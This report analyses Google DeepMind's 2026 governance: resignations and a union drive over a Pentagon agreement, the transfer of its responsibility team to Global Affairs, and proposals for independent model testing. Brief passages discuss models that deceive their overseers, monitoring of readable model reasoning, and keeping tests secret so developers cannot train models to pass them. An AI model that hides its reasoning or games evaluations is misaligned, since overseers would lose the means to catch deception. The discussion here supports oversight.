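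Turner's case also crosses the division between safety and responsibility work. He came from technical safety but objected to weapons and surveillance, which responsibility reviewers usually handled. He also had a technical objection. He expected that a classified network would normally have nobody trained to check a model's written reasoning for deception, which would make a model working against its users harder to catch. The Pentagon could train such people, so this objection depends on what the military does with the system.

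### Resignations and the union drive

Turner resigned in June 2026. René Mayrhofer, the director responsible for Android's security, also left over the agreement, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August several employees had said publicly that they resigned over the agreement. Dean left that month to start a company with colleagues, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

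The employees' other channel was a union. In May, DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that its UK staff as a whole had not voted to unionize. The members and another union, Unite, asked Google to bargain with them on behalf of about 1,000 people at the London office.

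AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported that Google rejected a move by DeepMind's UK staff to unionize but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. If talks fail, British unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognize them. By August the two sides were arguing about which employees the union would represent.

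In October Sofia Liguori, who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her farewell letter, which asked colleagues to "stay human". She also published her employment contract, which barred her from criticizing DeepMind for the rest of her life. Google is now looking into changing these employment contracts, including existing ones, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The ban on criticism is another reason to expect that some internal objections never became public.

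In early December 2026 the London staff, by then about 1,200 people, were preparing to vote on the union. Steinhorn reports that its supporters want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially those involving automated killing and surveillance. Management's lawyers argue that a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Even if the union won this right, Google could still give the work to someone else when an employee refused it. The right would come close to a veto only if enough people with rare skills refused at once, the same kind of leverage Turner had hoped to find in Dean.

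There is no public sign that Google has changed the Pentagon agreement in response to any of this.

### Which side had more power

| Case | Who objected | Channel | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending system, 2020 | Google Cloud's ethics reviewers | Committee vote | The committee | Refused |
| Bard, 2023 | Responsibility reviewers | Risk evaluation | Gennai or senior leaders, depending on the account | Launched with safeguards |
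| AI Principles, 2025 | Engineers; side unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Hassabis and Manyika announced it | Pledge removed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | UK parliamentarians | Open letter after release | Unclear | Model card published late |
| Drone contest, 2026 | Probably responsibility reviewers | Ethics review | Unclear | Withdrawn |
| Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Employees from many teams, including AGI safety | Petitions, a proposal, resignations | Google's senior management | Signed |

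Responsibility reviewers, or similar reviewers at Google Cloud, took part in every known refusal that began with a formal review. AGI safety researchers are not known to have stopped any launch or contract. This is partly because the two groups have different jobs. Responsibility staff judged hundreds of projects a year, while the Frontier Safety Framework requires special approval only for models that reach high levels of dangerous ability. Google has not reported a case in which that requirement stopped a release.

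Neither side is known to have stopped anything that Google's most senior executives clearly wanted. Bard was Google's response to a competitor that had surprised it, and the Pentagon was pressing every large AI company to accept its terms. A lending system or a $100 million contest mattered much less to a company of Google's size. The $10 billion cloud contract of 2018 is the main exception, but Google may not have qualified for the work anyway.

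Hassabis has defended relying on trusted people who have a say in decisions. In a passage Turner quotes, he doubted that a governance board would make the right choice under real pressure. A board can fail, as the short life of Google's external advisory council in 2019 suggests. Turner answers that a single executive faces the same pressure with less openness and has more to lose, both in money and in friendships with colleagues. He accepts that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse. But outsiders could not see such successes, whereas a board that had to report when management overruled it would leave a record.

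The available evidence suggests that Google's reviewers could stop a project only if senior executives let the refusal stand. This judgment would change if records showed a reviewer or council blocking a launch that Pichai or Hassabis had argued for, or if a breakdown of the more than 500 reviews Google carried out in 2023 showed that reviewers often rejected important products.

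## The 2026 transfer of the responsibility team to Global Affairs

The power of Google's reviewers depends on senior executives, so it matters which executives they work for. In August 2026 Google replaced the head of its AI laboratory, and a month later it moved the responsibility team out of the laboratory.

### New management for the laboratory

On August 5, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He had worked with Hassabis for more than 13 years and had started DeepMind's deep learning team.

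Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis wanted to hand over daily operations and concentrate on how AGI will affect the world. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delayed models and a string of prominent departures. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) cites two people who said Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had also been urging important AI staff to put everything into Gemini so that Alphabet could catch up with its rivals. These explanations are compatible, since Hassabis may have wanted to leave daily management at the same time as Google wanted someone to concentrate on Gemini.

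Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They thought losing Hassabis as chief executive without a replacement meant that Google was absorbing the laboratory. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend and said many colleagues were upset.

The change also meant that anyone in the laboratory who wanted to delay a model had to persuade Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for both Gemini's development and the Gemini app, or go to Pichai, who had just told staff that the company had to keep moving fast. Hassabis could advise both men but no longer ran the laboratory. It is unclear whether he would have been more willing to delay a model, since there is no public record of him stopping one on a reviewer's advice.

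### The transfer and the objections to it

By August 27, Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Google would move the AI responsibility team to Global Affairs in early September. She had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The transfer was part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google.

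Some of the roughly 90 people on the team told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, they thought this would make it harder to ask the right research questions. For example, a researcher studying emotional reliance would want to know early if developers planned to let Gemini remember earlier conversations, because users may become more attached to a chatbot that remembers them. A researcher who learns of the feature only when it is finished can still test it but can no longer influence its design. DIGITIMES reported a similar worry about cybersecurity threats in new models.

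Some members asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. There was a practical case for refusing, because the team might have lost people it needed. The requests are the best evidence of how seriously some staff took the problem, because changing jobs is a bigger step than complaining on a message board. The number of people who asked is not public.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety programs. It told the *Journal* that it was bringing its responsibility teams "closer together" and so strengthening their ability to inform safety for its models and products. Sharing methods and staff could help. For instance, Trust and Safety reviewers who see user complaints could tell the laboratory's former testers what to look for in the next model. But the statement did not address the objections about independence and access, since a team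 can work closely with other reviewers and still learn about a new model too late.

The evidence on both sides predates the move, so the staff and Google were both predicting what would happen. Nearly all of that evidence comes from a single newspaper report.

### Independence and access

The staff's two main objections concern independence and access. Evaluators are independent if they do not answer to people who gain from a model's launch, and they have access if they can examine the model early and closely enough for their findings to change something.

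Evaluators' independence depends on more than whom they report to. Anyone who controls their pay, budget, computing time or permission to publish can influence them without overruling a finding. For example, an evaluator who expects to lose engineers after an unwelcome report has a reason to soften it.

The value of access depends partly on when evaluators get it. Suppose developers finish training a model on March 1 and plan to release it on April 15. A weapons test takes two weeks, and a study of whether users become dependent on the model takes ten. If the evaluators get the model on March 1, they can finish the weapons test by the middle of the month, which leaves the developers about four weeks to strengthen the safeguards. If they get it on April 5, they can't finish either study before the release. To finish the dependence study in time, they would need an early version by about February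 4, while the model was still in training. Late access is therefore a bigger problem for the staff who study chatbots' psychological effects than for the chemists.

Access also includes what evaluators can see. A weapons tester learns more from a version without safeguards than from the finished product, because the safeguards hide what an attacker could get by removing them. Evaluators also learn some things informally, for example when an engineer mentions over lunch that a new training method has made the model unusually persuasive. A written right to examine models can replace early copies, but it can't easily replace these conversations.

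The two properties can conflict. People who sit next to developers hear about problems early, but they may come to share the developers' deadlines and become their friends. People in a distant department are freer to criticize the developers' work but may know less about it. This conflict is avoidable. A company's internal auditors often work in the same building as the people they check and have a right to see their records, but report to someone else.

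### Three lines of defense

Banks and other companies often divide the management of risk into three "lines of defense". Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies govern themselves, applied this model to them in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023):

- **First line:** the people who build and sell the product also manage its risks from day to day.
- **Second line:** specialists in risk, compliance or ethics help those people, watch them and challenge their decisions.
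- **Third line:** internal auditors check whether everyone else is doing this properly, and they report to the board of directors.

Schuett argues that AI companies could use the three lines of defense model to find risks that nobody is managing and to help directors oversee managers. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because each of the three groups can assume that another has checked something, and a second or third line without early access can only confirm what the builders tell it.

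King's team mostly belonged to the second line, because it tested models that other people had built. The Gemini Safety engineers, who build the safeguards, belong to the first line, and the AGI safety researchers have moved toward it as they have worked more on Gemini. If the responsibility team reported to the head of the laboratory, the same executive oversaw both the builders and some of the people who were supposed to challenge them. Schuett's model is therefore a better argument for the transfer than the one Google gave.

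The table compares four places where Google could put such a team. The ratings are judgments based on the definitions above, not measurements.

| Placement | Independence from those who launch models | Early access to models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | Low | High | One executive is responsible for the models and for their evaluators |
| Trust and Safety | Moderate | Moderate; better for products than for models in training | Urgent product problems crowd out long studies |
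| Global Affairs | Moderate | Uncertain | The division also has to defend Google's products to governments |
| Reporting to the board | High | Low, unless the team has a right to it | Directors are part-time and far from daily decisions |

#### Inside the laboratory

This placement gives an evaluator the best chance of changing a model while it is still in training. However, it relies on the executive in charge to handle bad news well, and after August 2026 that executive was also responsible for the Gemini app. Outside reviewers could partly make up for the evaluator's lack of independence, but only if Google let them publish.

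#### Trust and Safety

Google's central product-safety organization already runs red-teaming exercises and learns about users' problems after a launch, so it is well suited to testing finished products. It is less suited to research on dependence, because staff who constantly handle urgent cases rarely get ten uninterrupted weeks for a study.

Google's Trust and Safety team belongs to Global Affairs, so the responsibility team could end up within Trust and Safety, beside it, or in the compliance office that once housed the Responsible Innovation team. Google has not published the responsibility team's new reporting line within Global Affairs.

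#### Global Affairs

Global Affairs is more than a lobbying organization, since compliance specialists are a standard part of the second line. Its staff also have a reason to find problems early, because they have to explain harmful products to regulators. They don't build Gemini, so a delay is less likely to look like their own failure.

But they do have an interest in what evaluators find. Suppose King's researchers find that heavy users of Gemini become lonelier, while colleagues in the same division are arguing against a law on chatbots for teenagers. Publishing the study would weaken Google's case and might help people who want to sue. The division would benefit if the researchers warned the company quickly but didn't publish. So the transfer may threaten the team's freedom to publish more than its freedom to criticize Gemini internally. The conflict affects weapons tests less, since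 Google already withholds many of their details for security reasons.

Pichai, as chief executive, oversees both Global Affairs and the laboratory. The transfer separated the evaluators from Kavukcuoglu, but they remain under Pichai, to whom Kavukcuoglu reports. If King and Kavukcuoglu disagreed about a model, Pichai could side with either.

#### Reporting to the board

Only this placement would put the team beyond the chief executive's control. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, lists five choices a company must make about such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. The paper treats whether the board's decisions should bind the company as part of the choice about decision-making.

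Their list shows why a reporting line to the board would not be enough by itself. A team could report to Alphabet's directors and still have to ask Kavukcuoglu's staff for a copy of each model. It would also need a budget that managers could not cut and a rule about what happens after a bad result. The 2024 shareholder proposal to put AI under the board's audit committee would have created the reporting line, but not necessarily the rest.

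Directors are not neutral either, since they must act in the company's interests. Brin, a longtime director, wanted staff to put everything into Gemini. A board can do more about a manager who hides a risk from the company than about a risk the company has decided to accept.

The strongest arrangement would probably combine two of the four. The evaluators would work in the laboratory, with a written right to early copies of every model, and would report anything serious to the directors. The transfer did nearly the opposite, moving the evaluators away from the models while leaving them under the same chief executive.

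### Google's earlier reason for the opposite move

Google wanted the 2026 transfer to bring its responsibility teams closer together, whereas in April 2024 Pichai had wanted the responsible AI researchers to be closer to the models. The company has not explained why the earlier reason no longer applied or now mattered less.

There are several possible explanations for the transfer. By 2026 the laboratory had a formal procedure for testing models, so evaluators may have depended less on personal contact with developers. Google may also have found that teams in different divisions were duplicating tests. Or the executives integrating the laboratory with the rest of Google may have moved the responsibility staff for the same reason they moved everyone else, without much thought about what this team needed. The third fits the timing best, but there is no direct evidence for it.

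The two moves are also partly consistent, because half of the 2024 plan was to put other reviewers together in Trust and Safety. One group that had recently moved there, Responsible Innovation, had about 30 people, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. In 2026 Google extended the approach to a team about three times as large, whose work included testing new models.

Those tests are the hardest part to reconcile with the earlier reason, because testers checking whether the next Gemini can help with a nuclear weapon need to be close to the model as much in 2026 as in 2024. The responsibility team also left the part of the company that held both the model and its best-known product, the Gemini app.

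### What stayed in Google DeepMind

The technical safety researchers appear to have stayed. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, still described Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan as DeepMind safety researchers when they published an essay in mid-September. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, likewise described Shane Legg as Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. These descriptions cover only three people, however, and do not establish what happened to every group around them.

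If the testers did leave as planned, the work on misuse is now split between two divisions. A weapons expert finds a question that Gemini should not have answered, an engineer changes the safeguard, and the expert tries again. They may repeat this many times before a release. When both work in the laboratory, a shared manager can tell the engineer to treat the repair as urgent. Now the request may have to go from Global Affairs to the laboratory, where the engineer has to fit it in with other work.

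The AGI safety researchers, by contrast, both study loss of control and help build the defenses against it, so they kept their access but gained no independence. Google moved the evaluators of weapons risks and chatbots' psychological effects away from the developers, but left those who study whether a model could deceive its overseers close to them. There is no public explanation for the difference, which may reflect the old division between the teams.

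King may be one remaining link between her staff and the laboratory. If she still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, she can learn about the laboratory's projects when they come before it. That would help with large decisions but would not replace her staff's daily contact with the developers.

Little is known about the team's work since the move. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon included tests for weapons and manipulation, but much of that work could predate the transfer. Also in October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* covered two resignations, but these concerned military agreements and are not evidence about the transfer.

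A fairer test would compare how far ahead of release the team received models before and after September 2026. If that time fell from two months to two weeks, the staff were right about access. The most informative sign of independence would be a published study that makes Gemini look bad, since it would show that Global Affairs can tolerate unwelcome findings. The absence of such a study would be harder to interpret, because a study may take a year and may not find anything alarming.

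### The DeepMind Institute

On September 16, 2026, about two weeks after the planned date of the transfer, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI and its effects on society. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika are its directors, and Legg is also managing editor. According to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), the directors want to make complicated research accessible to the public and to show that researchers disagree.

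DeepMind Institute pages describe it as a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, though its name suggests a research organization. Authors write for themselves, and their essays do not represent Google's official view. This gives them some freedom, but Google does not have to follow their advice.

Several essays deal with structural risks, which the AGI safety team had left out of its 2025 plan. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies for coping with economic disruption from AI. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may come from many AI agents working together, with abilities no single model has. People would then have to govern a network of agents and humans. A company that tests one model at a time could miss harm that arises only when thousands of copies interact.

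The institute gives people a place to publish on such problems but does not make anyone responsible for solving them. It has not taken over the responsibility team's tests or user studies, and it is not a successor to the AGI Safety Council, although Legg led both. It also has no known part in reviewing launches, so Google could release a chatbot that fosters emotional reliance even if a researcher had published an essay there about that problem.

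Two of the first essays nevertheless bear on independence and access. Shah and Dragan want developers to preserve models' readable reasoning, which gives overseers a way to notice deception. InternetUA reports that their options include having developers limit how many steps of computation a model can perform in sequence without leaving a readable trace, or requiring them to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. Either would protect a kind of access that does not depend on where evaluators work, because when a model's reasoning is unreadable, even the engineers working on it can't read it.

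Hassabis proposes a standards body led by the United States that would test the most advanced models from every company. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, developers could be required to pass them before releasing a model in the country. The body would first design tests with the companies, and later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

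Such a body would be more independent than any team inside Google, and it would have a veto if passing became compulsory. But its access would be more limited. Thirty days would be enough for the two-week weapons test in the example above but not for the ten-week study of dependence. Even if governments adopted the proposal, Google would still need its own researchers, with much earlier access to the models, to find harm that develops slowly.
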